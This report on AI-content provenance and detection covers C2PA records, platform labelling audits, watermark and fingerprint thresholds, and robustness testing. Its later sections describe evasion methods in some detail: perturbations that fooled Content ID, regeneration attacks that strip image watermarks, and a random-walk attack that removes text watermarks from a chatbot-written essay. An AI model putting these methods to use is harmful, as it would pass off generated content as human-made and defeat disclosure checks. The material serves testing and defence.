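Finally, the agent posts the picture on a social platform, which makes smaller, more compressed copies for different screens. None of them matches the signed hash. The platform could sign a new record for each copy, stating that it had only resized the picture. It could also read the original record, add an "AI" label and discard the record, or discard it unread.

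Some files lose their record even earlier. When OpenAI still ran Sora, the download button kept the record, but The Decoder found that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a video without one. A version of Sora for software developers didn't add a record.

### Which platforms keep and show the record

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a record naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and they had to click on the description to see its note about "altered or synthetic content". The reporters tested only one video, but the same result on all eight platforms is unlikely to be chance.

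In a larger test in October 2025, the online publication Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok had promised in May 2024 to label AI content from other companies' tools by reading the records attached to it, but in Indicator's test TikTok labelled only content from its own tool.

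Indicator repeated the audit in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Results also varied with the tool that made the file and the device used to upload it. Some failures began at the generator. Meta's own tool did not seem to attach records, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Both audits took place before the EU's marking rules applied, so the figures may be better now.

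A label doesn't show that the platform kept the record. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Some labels also don't come from the record. Young and colleagues posted one image, made with Microsoft Designer in February 2026, to five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically. The labels in their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube appeared after the uploader switched on an AI disclosure, which someone trying to deceive people would leave off.

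### Recovering a lost record

A generator can prepare for this loss by storing a copy of the record in an online repository and putting the record's reference number into the picture as a watermark. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes the process for TrustMark, a watermark that Adobe's service supports. A checker reads the number from the picture, sends it to the repository and gets the record back. If there is no watermark, the checker can search with a fingerprint. C2PA recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint.

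The checker must then confirm that the recovered record belongs to this file, and the only certain test is the cryptographic hash. The table shows the result of that test in six cases.

| What happened | Record the checker finds | Does the hash match? |
|---|---|---|
| A platform deleted the record but left the picture data alone | The right one | Yes |
| A platform compressed the picture | The right one | No |
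| Somebody erased a person from the picture | The record of the earlier version | No |
| The fingerprint matched a similar picture | Another picture's record | No |
| Somebody copied the watermark from another picture | Another picture's record | No |
| The repository had no entry or did not answer | None | No test possible |

A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the picture was harmlessly compressed, seriously edited, or paired with a record that belongs to a different picture. In the last case, the record's signature is genuine, which makes the mistake more convincing. If the record includes a thumbnail, a person who compares it with the picture will probably notice a different scene, but a small thumbnail may not reveal a small edit.

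Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and the hash matched in all of them. The record was still attached in 16, and a watermark led to a stored copy in the other four. They suggest that public checkers should show only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to investigators. This cautious rule would exclude most recovered records for pictures that a platform has compressed, whose records most need recovering. A checker could instead show the stored record as a possible earlier version, with its thumbnail, and warn that the file has changed.

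There is also no central repository. Each operator runs its own, and C2PA's members are still discussing how a checker should find the right one. If an operator shuts down its repository, the watermark may still be readable, but the number in it will no longer lead to a record.

### Everybody has to cooperate

Content ID needs no help from uploaders, and what happened to a file earlier matters only if it changed the sound or picture too much to match. A signed record has to survive every program, messaging app and website the file passes through. If there are five of them, and each independently keeps the record 80% of the time, the record survives about 33% of the time. At 90% each, it survives about 59% of the time.

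The uploader may also want to remove the record. C2PA's security guidance says the standard does not protect against complete removal. A platform could recover missing records by looking up every upload by watermark or fingerprint, which would make the system more like Content ID. But the platform would then have to do the searching, and a fingerprint search would bring back the false matches and privacy problems of a large database.

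Signed records work better for people who want to be believed. A news agency can sign its photographs, send them to newspapers that preserve the records, and let readers check that nobody has altered the photographs. Everyone in that chain has a reason to keep the record intact. The estate agent has less reason to do so, and someone spreading a fake video has none.

### When there is no record

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a C2PA record as evidence when it is present but draws no conclusion from its absence. OpenAI applies the same rule in its public checker, which gives no verdict on a picture if it finds neither a record nor a watermark.

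A short calculation supports this. Let *p* be the share of pictures that are AI-generated, *a* the share of those that still have a record when they reach a reader, and *c* the same share for photographs. The probability that a picture without a record is AI-generated is

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

Suppose half of all pictures are AI-generated and the rest are photographs, and that 10% of the AI-generated pictures and 2% of the photographs still have a record. A picture without a record then has a 48% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50% before anyone checked. In this case, a missing record is only very slight evidence that the picture is a real photograph.

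Now suppose nearly every camera signs its pictures and platforms preserve the records, so 90% of photographs have a record, while the share of AI pictures with one stays at 10% because people remove the records. (These shares are invented.) The chance that a picture without a record is AI-generated rises to 90%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring removal would require people to suspect content that lacks a record, and therefore would require records on all content, synthetic or not.

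Photographers whose cameras can't create signed records would be at a disadvantage. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA support, the M11-P, in October 2023, and Young and colleagues list newer models from Canon, Nikon and Google. Californian law will require new cameras and phones to offer such records from 2028, but people will keep using their old ones for years. A witness who films a police beating on an old phone can't add a signed camera record afterwards. Signing the file later proves only that it existed at the time of signing, and only if the timestamp is sound. Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as records become common, and note that formal provenance tools may be unavailable to people filming human rights abuses. Until records are nearly universal, a platform should show nothing when a record is missing, because a label such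 as "unverified" would mostly penalise people for their equipment.

### Records that identify people

A signed record may put witnesses who do have a supporting camera at risk, because it can help somebody find them. The standard signature usually identifies a company or device, not a person. A separate, optional extension, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person sign statements about a file in a way they can't easily deny later. Photographers who want credit may find this useful, but it is dangerous if they later have to deny taking the picture.

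A record can also identify people without naming them. The time, the location and the camera model may narrow down who stood on a street corner. If an editor crops a bystander out of a photograph, the thumbnail in the earlier record may still show the bystander's face. For AI images, the standard allows the record to include the prompt, which could contain a customer's name or a medical detail.

The specification lets a later editor remove most statements from earlier records, as long as the editor notes the removal in the new record. The list of actions and the hash have to stay. Removing a statement doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not change the copy in a repository, whose operator sets its own privacy policy. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* discusses the records as a new source of data for others to store and use.

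Platforms that delete all metadata currently protect some of these people by accident. If platforms start preserving records, as the EU Code encourages, they will also preserve locations and thumbnails that the uploader may not know about. C2PA "strongly" encourages developers to let creators control what a record includes, but doesn't require it. A buyer should therefore check whether a program shows users the whole record before they publish, and whether it leaves out names and locations unless they choose to add them.

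## Setting the threshold and testing against ordinary edits

Unlike a signature check, a fingerprint or watermark detector needs a score threshold. To choose it well, a builder needs to know how ordinary editing changes scores, how high unmarked files sometimes score, and what share of the files the software checks will be marked. Content ID's early users had none of this information, but one tried to work some of it out.

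### One song, 82 uploads

In April 2009 Scott Smitelli, a YouTube user, set out to discover how much a song could change before Content ID stopped recognising it. YouTube disclosed so little about the system that Smitelli had to proceed by trial and error, as Benedetto noted in *Analyzing YouTube's Audio Fingerprinter*. Smitelli uploaded 82 videos with altered versions of one song, "I Know What Boys Like" by the Waitresses. EFF published the main results:

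| Change to the song | What Content ID did |
|---|---|
| Volume raised or lowered by 48 decibels | Caught it |
| Pitch or tempo changed | Caught it up to about 5% |
| Constant background noise added | Caught it up to about 45% noise |
| Song re-recorded with a camcorder | Caught it at 5 and 31 feet, missed it at 12 |
| First 30 seconds muted | Missed it |
| Everything after the first 30 seconds muted | Caught it |

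Smitelli could no longer hear the song after lowering its volume by 48 decibels, which makes the sound wave about 250 times smaller. Content ID still identified it, which makes sense if its fingerprint, like Shazam's, depends on where the peaks are rather than how loud they are.

The camcorder result is odd, since a recording from 31 feet should be worse than one from 12. All three recordings may have scored close to the threshold, so that small differences in the room decided which ones passed. One upload at each distance is too few to show this, though twenty might have been enough.

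Smitelli concluded from the muting tests that the database held only the opening 30 seconds of this song. If so, no threshold could have let the software match later parts of the song, because it had nothing to compare them with. All the uploads contained the same song, so the test could measure how often the software missed it, but not how often the software flagged videos that didn't contain it. About eighteen months later, Smitelli warned in *YouTube vs. Fair Use* that some of the findings might already be out of date.

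### When altered songs became ordinary

An ordinary musical edit can exceed a tolerance of 5%. Raising a song by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano, increases every frequency by 5.9%. Audible Magic mentions a Weezer track that somebody had raised by a semitone so that guitarists could play along without retuning. The uploader wasn't trying to avoid detection, but the change was larger than those Content ID reliably caught in 2009.

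Much larger changes later became fashionable, as TikTok users sped up pop songs and record labels began releasing official sped-up versions. Pex, a company that sells audio matching, tracked a sample of known songs on more than 20 platforms. Mills (2024) reports in *The state of modified audio* that 38.03% of the songs Pex found on TikTok in 2023 had a changed speed or pitch, up from 24.55% in 2022. The share was about 19% across all platforms and over 55% on SoundCloud. Audible Magic said in 2024 that as much as half the music on platforms with user uploads was altered.

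Both companies behind these figures sell software for finding altered songs. Pex counted even very small changes, from 1% in speed or one cent in pitch. A cent is a hundredth of a semitone, or about 0.06% in frequency. Hardly anyone could hear a change that small, and an ordinary fingerprint would still match, so the 38% is not the share of songs that a standard system would miss. But neither company can count songs altered so heavily that its own software fails to recognise them.

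The size of the changes matters more to a builder than their number. Audible Magic says small alterations are more common, but that a "significant number" of songs differ from the original by 20% or more. Among the larger changes, speeding up is about four times as common as slowing down. Mills (2023) had earlier reported speed changes ranging from 25% slower to 50% faster.

A detector's true positive rate depends on how heavily people edit. Suppose a fingerprint catches 99% of songs that people have changed by less than 5%, and 20% of those they have changed by more. If 2% of uploads have the larger changes, the true positive rate is about 97%. If sped-up songs become popular and raise that share to 20%, the rate drops to about 83%, even though the detector is the same.

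Testers should therefore base a test set on the edits users currently make, and update it as those edits change. Searching for labelled examples is a poor way to collect one, since only 0.16% of the content Pex identified had "sped up" or "nightcore" (a style of fast, high-pitched remix) in the title. Testers have to sample what people post and measure the changes. For AI-generated pictures, the sample will probably include many screenshots, captions and crops to fit a phone screen, but the proportions will differ between a dating app and a newspaper's inbox.

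### Thirty edits to a photograph

Google ran the most detailed published test of a watermark that companies use. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of Google's image watermark offered to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 kinds of edit that anyone can make on a phone or a computer, including rotations, flips, compression, noise, colour filters and added text or logos.

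In one round, software chose the strength of each edit at random within a set range. In the "worst" round, it used the most severe setting. Human raters had helped set the ranges so that the edited pictures kept reasonable quality and the same meaning. "Worst-case" here therefore means heavy ordinary editing and excludes edits made to defeat the detector, which need a different kind of test.

The table shows the true positive rates at an average false positive rate of 0.1%. WAM, a watermark from Meta's researchers, came second overall.

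| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, maximum strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Spatial edits such as rotation, maximum strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combinations of edits, maximum strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

At maximum strength, SynthID-O would miss 28 pictures in 10,000 and WAM would miss 1,663. Combinations of edits were the hardest for both, and the other watermarks in the test did much worse, with rates between about 4% and 31%. This is a practical problem because pictures that circulate have usually been through several edits, and a watermark that survives each one separately may not survive them all together. For example, someone crops a picture and adds a caption, a platform compresses it, and someone else takes a screenshot.

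Gowal and colleagues used one threshold for every edit because, in real use, the edits made to a file are unknown. They say earlier studies overlooked this and so reported results that were too optimistic. They also criticise tests that use a single strength for each edit, since a neural network may work after a 90-degree rotation but fail after a slight one. However, their 0.1% false positive rate is an average over the edits, so the rate for some edits may be higher.

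Google chose the edits and had trained its watermark to survive common ones, which gave it an advantage over systems designed for other edits. The photographs were also fairly easy material, and the robustness test left out the logos, pixel art and similar pictures that Google found difficult to mark invisibly. The results apply to the partner version, and as Rijo points out, Google has published no accuracy rates for the public detector.

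### From a score to a threshold

To set a threshold for SynthID, Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing each suspect file with a large collection of files known to be unmarked. If the collection contains *n* files, and *k* of them score at least as high as the suspect file, the software calculates

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1).

Suppose four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being examined. Then *p* is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If the software reports a match only when *p* is 0.1% or less, it will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average. With only 500 unmarked pictures, the smallest possible *p* would be about 0.2%, so the software could never report a match at that threshold.

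Researchers have often calculated very low false positive rates from a formula that treats each bit of the watermark as a coin toss. Gowal and colleagues avoid this because real bits don't behave that way. Counting how many unmarked files the detector flags requires no such assumption, but the files must resemble those that people will submit. If they don't, the measured rate can be too low. Dao and colleagues found that a text detector whose makers had set its threshold from a sample exceeded its advertised false positive rate on Python code.

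The collection should include edited pictures as well as clean ones. If it contains several edited copies of the same picture, the mathematical guarantee is weaker and the rate could reach twice the target, although Gowal and colleagues never saw this happen in practice.

With a second collection, of marked files, the software can also answer "uncertain". It reports "no mark" only when a file scores lower than nearly all marked files, and "uncertain" when the score falls between that level and the threshold for reporting a mark. Google's public portal gives only two answers, so "not detected" covers both a picture that just missed the threshold and one with no trace of a signal. A newspaper would probably treat those two pictures differently if it could tell them apart.

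### The same detector in different queues

A false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't mean that 99.9% of matches are right. That share also depends on how many of the checked files are marked. If *s* is the share of marked files, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of matches that are right is

*st* / [*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

Using SynthID-O's published figures of 99.72% and 0.1%, a million checks would give these results:

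| Share of checked files that are marked | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,720 | 900 | 99.1% |
| 1% | 9,972 | 990 | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

The last row would apply to an archive of photographs stored before any company used the watermark, where every match would be wrong however good the detector.

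Fact-checkers are nearer the top of the table, because people send them pictures that already look suspicious. Full Fact, a British charity, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. Some of that content comes from generators that add no watermark, and some has lost its watermark. If 40% of it still had a readable watermark, about a tenth of the charity's queue would be marked, and the charity could trust nearly every match. If a platform scanned all its users' holiday photographs with the same software, half its matches might be wrong.

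When few files are marked, detecting more of them barely raises the share of matches that are correct. With one marked file in a thousand, replacing SynthID-O's true positive rate with WAM's 83.37% would lower that share only from 50% to 45%. Reducing false matches has a much larger effect. If a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and the true positive rate to 90%, then 90% of matches would be correct. The platform would miss about 100 more marked files per million checks but wrongly flag about 900 fewer unmarked ones.

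A platform can also work backwards from the consequence it has chosen. If *r* is the share of matches that have to be right, the false positive rate can be at most

*f* = *st*(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *s*)*r*].

In the earlier example, one file in a thousand is marked, and the platform should remove a file only if it is at least 90% sure. *f* then comes to about one in 9,000. For a label that needs only 50%, one in 1,000 is enough. These percentages are averages over all matches. A file that barely passes the threshold is less likely to be marked than the average match, so a platform that plans to remove files should also look at the score.

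The share of marked files will change as more companies adopt watermarks, and a platform rarely knows it exactly. The platform can roughly estimate it by checking a random sample of uploads by other means, such as asking uploaders for originals. All these calculations assume that the rates from Google's test hold outside the laboratory.

### SynthID in public use

In July 2026, people on Reddit and X shared a picture that seemed to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. McConnell had gone into hospital in June and made few public appearances since, so the picture was believable. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture and reported that it was AI-generated. According to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark had survived screenshots and reposting on both platforms.

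This is good evidence that the watermark can survive ordinary circulation, but not of how often it does, because fakes that have lost the mark or came from generators outside the scheme don't lead to news stories about the mark.

An investigation in January 2026 had gone less well. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during an arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene, in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Reporters from The Intercept, an American news site, asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check the White House picture for SynthID. Their article, *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored…*, describes three answers:

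| Check | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|
| Before publication | SynthID indicated that Google AI had probably generated or changed all or part of the picture |
| After Google failed to reproduce the result | The picture was an "authentic photograph", with no mention of SynthID |
| Less than an hour later | According to SynthID, Google AI had not made the picture |

The White House didn't dispute that somebody had doctored the picture. It was unclear whether that person had used Google's tools, which The Intercept had already reported as fact. Either the first check raised a false alarm or the third missed a real mark, and the reporters had no independent way to find out which. Google never explained the discrepancy. It asked for the exact wording of the first request, which the reporters hadn't kept.

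Maarten Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, ran into a similar contradiction that summer and tested it. Schenk's test, described in *Warning*, used a picture and a video made with Gemini, and a picture and a video from a phone camera. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one real file and one AI-generated file and asked about each in turn. Gemini gave the first file's result for the second file every time.

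Four of the eight answers were therefore wrong, two of them false alarms and two misses. Yet the watermark detector may have been right all eight times. Gemini displayed a notice for each file that it was contacting the detector, and Schenk suspected that Gemini then mixed up the results. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and Schenk's tests seemed to confirm this. The fault doesn't explain The Intercept's first result, because the reporters uploaded the White House picture before the others.

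In October, two weeks after Google opened its standalone portal to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests the tool was at least partly at fault, but the denials aren't proof. A staff member may have retouched an image, or a phone's editing software may have used AI without making this obvious. Comparing each image with the original camera file would be the best way to find out.

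### Signal, threshold or interface

These cases look alike to a user, who sees a wrong or contradictory answer, but they may have different causes, and a remedy for one cause won't fix another.

| Source of the error | What happens | How a tester can recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | An edit destroys the mark, or an unmarked file happens to contain a similar pattern | Marked and unmarked files have overlapping scores | A stronger mark or a better detector |
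| Threshold | The scores separate the files well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | The errors disappear when the cut-off moves | Recalibration with files like the ones it got wrong |
| Interface | The user sees a different result from the one the detector returned | The logged score and the displayed answer disagree | Repairs to the software around the detector |

Schenk's case was almost certainly an interface error. The Intercept's may have been one too, since the picture stayed the same while the answers changed, but confirming that would require Google's logs. The politicians' images could belong in any of the three rows. If the threshold was at fault, Google could have raised it without retraining the network by adding high-scoring genuine photographs to its collection of unmarked files. Gowal and colleagues say that a company can update this collection while the system is running.

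Chatbots create a further problem because they can answer a question about a picture without using a detector. Gemini's statement that the White House picture was "authentic" may have been such an answer. In a 2026 Full Fact trial, chatbots made 39 major errors about false claims in five months. Most of the models Full Fact asked misidentified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. A company that offers detection through a chatbot should therefore display the detector's result separately, in fixed wording. A journalist who plans to publish a result should keep the file, the exact request and a screenshot, then repeat the check in a new session.

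### A test plan

A buyer can find many of these faults before deploying a detector. The plan below works for watermarks and stored fingerprints, and most of it also works for classifiers.

1. **Use the edits that people make.** Take a sample of files from the place where the detector will work, identify what people and software have done to them, and reproduce those edits in similar proportions. Test each edit at several strengths, including slight ones.
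2. **Combine the edits.** Thirty edits make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, even if the order doesn't matter. Nobody can test them all thoroughly, so start with common sequences, such as a crop, a caption, an upload and a screenshot.
3. **Vary the length and position of clips.** Cut audio and video into pieces of perhaps 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and take them from the beginning, middle and end. Smitelli's muted song would have looked like a complete success to someone who tested only the opening. For text, use short passages as well as whole documents.
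4. **Put unmarked files through the same edits.** Otherwise the test can't show whether an edit causes false alarms. Photographs that a newspaper stored before August 2023, when Google announced SynthID, are safe controls for that watermark. The set should also include recent pictures from current phones, with the original files to confirm their history.
5. **Test what the user will see.** Submit the same file several times, in new sessions and after other files, and compare the displayed answers with the detector's logs.
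6. **Keep some files back.** Set the threshold with one part of the collection and measure the error rates with another, because a threshold tends to look better on the files used to choose it.

The controls need to be as difficult as the files the system will check in practice. AI or Not, a company that sells an image classifier, advertises 98.9% accuracy on an academic set of real and AI-generated images. In May 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that such classifiers had wrongly flagged authentic pictures of the war in Iran. AI or Not's chief executive told NewsGuard that low image quality can sometimes contribute to a false positive. Pictures from a war zone are often low quality, so a newsroom would learn little from testing a classifier on clean photographs.

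The number of unmarked control files needed depends on the false-match rate the buyer wants to verify. If none of *n* independent unmarked files triggers a match, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Verifying a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 files, and verifying the rate of one in 9,000 from the removal example takes about 27,000. Ten edited copies of one photograph don't count as ten independent files, since a picture that scores high in one version will often score high in the others.

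Buyers should also ask for separate results for each kind of edit, file and user. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of colour photographs and 1.05% of black-and-white ones. If one photograph in 20 is black and white, the overall rate is 0.1%, as advertised. But a photographer who works only in black and white could expect about ten false alarms in every thousand pictures, 21 times the rate for a colleague who works only in colour.

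## Testing against people who edit to escape detection

A detector that handles thirty kinds of ordinary edit can still fail against someone who is trying to evade it. That person can choose an edit the test left out, check whether it escapes detection, and try again if it doesn't. To measure resistance to adversarial edits, testers have to imitate this trial and error as well as the edits themselves.

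### The contest around Content ID

Smitelli's results from 2009 showed uploaders roughly how far they had to change a song before Content ID missed it. Other uploaders mirrored the picture or put a frame around it. Companies that sell audio matching responded with fingerprints that tolerate larger changes, and YouTube's partners manually claimed some of the videos the software missed. We can't use the number of manual claims to measure how often evasion works, because it leaves out the copies nobody noticed.

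Some conditions favour the uploader. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that an uploader sends the file straight to the server, so a carefully calculated change doesn't have to survive being recorded by a microphone or camera. YouTube also has to set its thresholds cautiously because most uploads contain no registered work, so a copy may need to lose only a little similarity to escape. The uploader also learns the result quickly. Kaiser, the music professor, received a claim in less than three minutes.

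Other conditions favour YouTube. The audience wants a particular song, so the uploader can't change it beyond recognition. YouTube keeps its method secret, and it can search old uploads again with better software. A popular video is also more likely to attract the owner's attention. Evasion therefore works best for people who need it only briefly, such as those showing a pirated football match, which has to stay up for about ninety minutes. A pirated album has to escape detection after every improvement YouTube makes while it is online.

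### Two songs in 2019

Saadatpanah and colleagues tested whether someone could evade Content ID without knowing how it works. They built a neural-network version of a Shazam-style fingerprint and calculated small changes to the sound that would disrupt the fingerprint as much as possible. Then they submitted the altered clips to two real services to see whether changes that fooled their own network would fool those too.

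They used 30-second clips of two hits, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". AudioTag, a free music-recognition site, and Content ID both recognised the original clips and missed the altered ones. This table shows how large the changes had to be, as a share of the sound wave's full range.

| Kind of change | AudioTag | Content ID |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated to evade detection | 3% | 10% |
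| Random noise | 12% | 32% |

Fooling Content ID took changes about three times as large as fooling AudioTag did. Listeners could hardly notice the changes that fooled AudioTag. They could plainly hear the ones that fooled Content ID, but still recognised the songs at once. As the second row shows, a tester who tried only random noise would have concluded that Content ID could withstand changes three times larger than it really could.

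The researchers' own network was much easier to fool, because they knew everything about it. They removed 90% of its hashes with a 1.2% change that people could not hear. This suggests that YouTube's secrecy made evasion harder, although removing hashes is not quite the same as evading a whole service.

The experiment shows that evasion was possible in 2019, but it tested only two songs, and YouTube has had seven years to change its software. It doesn't show how often evasion would have worked on other songs or how often it would work now. The researchers also said that they were not audio experts and that they expected others to find changes that were harder to hear.

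### Pushing a picture away from its hash

To escape an image hash, an attacker only has to edit the picture until its hash differs from the original's by more bits than the threshold allows. In a search of 180 billion pictures, a 64-bit hash can allow at most four differing bits, so changing five (8% of the hash) would be enough. With 256 independent bits, the attacker would have to change 70 (27%). A larger database needs a stricter threshold, which makes evasion easier.

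Neural fingerprints can better withstand ordinary editing, but Saadatpanah and colleagues doubted that this would help much against a deliberate attack. They expected an image fingerprint trained to ignore noise, added borders and flips to survive those edits, but not changes calculated specifically to fool it. They based this prediction on research on other neural networks and did not test that fingerprint.

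Secrecy also matters, because when a platform computes the fingerprint on its own servers, an attacker has to submit a picture to learn whether an edit worked. With a public standard such as the International Standard Content Code, anyone can compute the code at home and see how far each edit has moved it. An open standard lets institutions share a registry, but it also lets attackers practise unnoticed. If they find an edit that makes the first search miss the original, a second, more careful comparison doesn't help.

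### Removing watermarks from pictures

Researchers have tested watermark removal far more thoroughly than Content ID evasion. Zhao and colleagues explain that the results depend on what the attacker has: examples of watermarked images, another generator, the detector's results, or details of the watermark.

The largest test was a watermark-removal competition at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, where 298 teams made 2,722 submissions. The organisers told teams the watermarking method in one track but not in the other. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* that the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping the quality high. Human reviewers checked the final rankings. The teams got feedback while they worked, which real attackers may not get, and the watermarks they attacked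 are now at least two years old.

Newer watermarks resist some edits better but are still weak against others. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues tested seven image watermarks, including their own, WaveMark, against 14 kinds of edit. Several of these used regeneration, in which another model partly turns a picture into noise and then rebuilds it. The table shows, for four of the watermarks, the share of hidden message bits that the detector still read correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

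| Watermark | Compression | Regeneration | Regeneration guided by the original | Prediction of the next video frame | Change to the model's compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 85% | 49% | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| SleeperMark | 100% | 99% | 88% | 83% | 42% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 36% |
| WaveMark | 100% | 98% | 79% | 54% | 89% |

WaveMark reports a match when at least 72% of the bits are right. It looks best in the last column, but some of its designers also invented that column's attack, which gave them an advantage over the other watermarks' designers. Predicting the next frame defeated most of the marks, but it also changed the pictures substantially. Each of the seven watermarks fell to 54% or lower against at least one of the 14 edits. An average over all 14 would hide this weakness, which matters because an attacker needs only one edit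 that works.

Müller and colleagues tested generators that produce a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. They set the detectors to a false positive rate of 1%. These are some of their results for two watermarks:

| Watermark | What the attacker knew | Kind of edit | Loss of quality | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndexMark | Nothing about the generator | One regeneration | Small to the eye | 52% |
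| IndexMark | Nothing about the generator | Repeated regeneration | Considerable | 3% |
| BitMark | Nothing about the generator | Calculated changes to pixels | Moderate | 88% |
| BitMark | Part of the generator and the rule behind the mark | Calculated changes to pixels | Very small | 0% |

No attacker without inside knowledge got BitMark's detection rate below 88%. Knowing part of the generator made little difference, but when the researchers also knew the mark's rule, they could erase the mark with almost no visible change. A company that uses BitMark's published default settings with a generator anyone can download therefore can't count on 88% detection. The mark was also fairly easy to forge.

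Neither of these 2026 evaluations included SynthID, so Google's customers can't read its resistance to removal from either table.

### Traces of the removal itself

Removing a watermark from a picture can leave traces that software can detect. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, trained six neural networks, each to recognise the output of one removal method. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean pictures, each network caught at least 99% of its method's outputs. A single network for all six methods caught 97.6%. The researchers ruled out simple explanations such as file size and metadata.

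They then ran each of five methods on 150 marked pictures and counted the outputs that no longer had the mark, stayed close to the original, and escaped the trace detector.

| Kind of removal | Mark gone | Close to the original | No trace detected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated changes to pixels | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighter regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
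| Prediction of the next video frame | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated small repaintings | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed all three tests, but the second test may be stricter than an attacker's own standard. A fake picture of a senator in a hospital bed can still deceive people even if the sheets have changed colour.

The trace detectors were also given examples of the exact methods they had to detect, so they might miss a new one. Ordinary compression, which social platforms apply to nearly everything, also weakened them. For one method, fairly strong compression reduced detection to about 75% at a false positive rate of 1%, and to 28% at a rate of 0.1%.

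Even the uncompressed result would not justify scanning a whole platform. If one picture in a thousand had been through a removal tool, only about 9% of the matches would be right at these rates. The test could be more useful to an investigator who already suspects a picture. A trace would still not prove that the picture was AI-generated, because someone could run an ordinary photograph through the same tool. Goonatilake and Ateniese note that for the type of watermark they studied, no practical test of the output could distinguish the two cases.

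The researchers also adjusted the outputs of one method until 99.97% of them got past a trace detector. A newly trained detector then separated the adjusted outputs from clean pictures almost perfectly. A platform can therefore check a picture from 2026 with a detector trained in 2027, much as Content ID can search old uploads again. But the researchers also showed that a remover could in theory leave no trace, if they can replace the fine detail with exactly the kind an unmarked picture would have had.

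### Why enough small changes defeat any watermark

Better engineering can make removal harder, but there is a mathematical argument that it can't make removal impossible. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the content. They proved that no watermark can be strong if the attacker has two things:

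- **A judge of quality.** The attacker can tell whether an edited version answers the original request as well as before.
- **A source of small edits.** The attacker can make random changes that often enough preserve the quality, and that together can reach a wide range of other good versions fairly quickly.

Suppose a student has a chatbot write an essay on the causes of the First World War. A vast number of essays would earn the same grade. Only a small share of them can match the watermark, or the detector would flag too many essays that people wrote.

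The student's software changes a few words and uses the judge to check whether the essay is still as good. If it is, the software keeps the change; otherwise, it restores the previous version. It repeats this many times. At first the essay closely resembles the original, but each accepted change turns it into a slightly different good essay. After enough changes, the final essay no longer depends on the original, much as the order of a well-shuffled deck of cards no longer depends on its starting order.

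The edits don't depend on the secret key, so they don't tend to produce marked essays. The chance that the final essay is flagged therefore falls to about the detector's false positive rate. The student doesn't need to know the key, or even which watermark was used.

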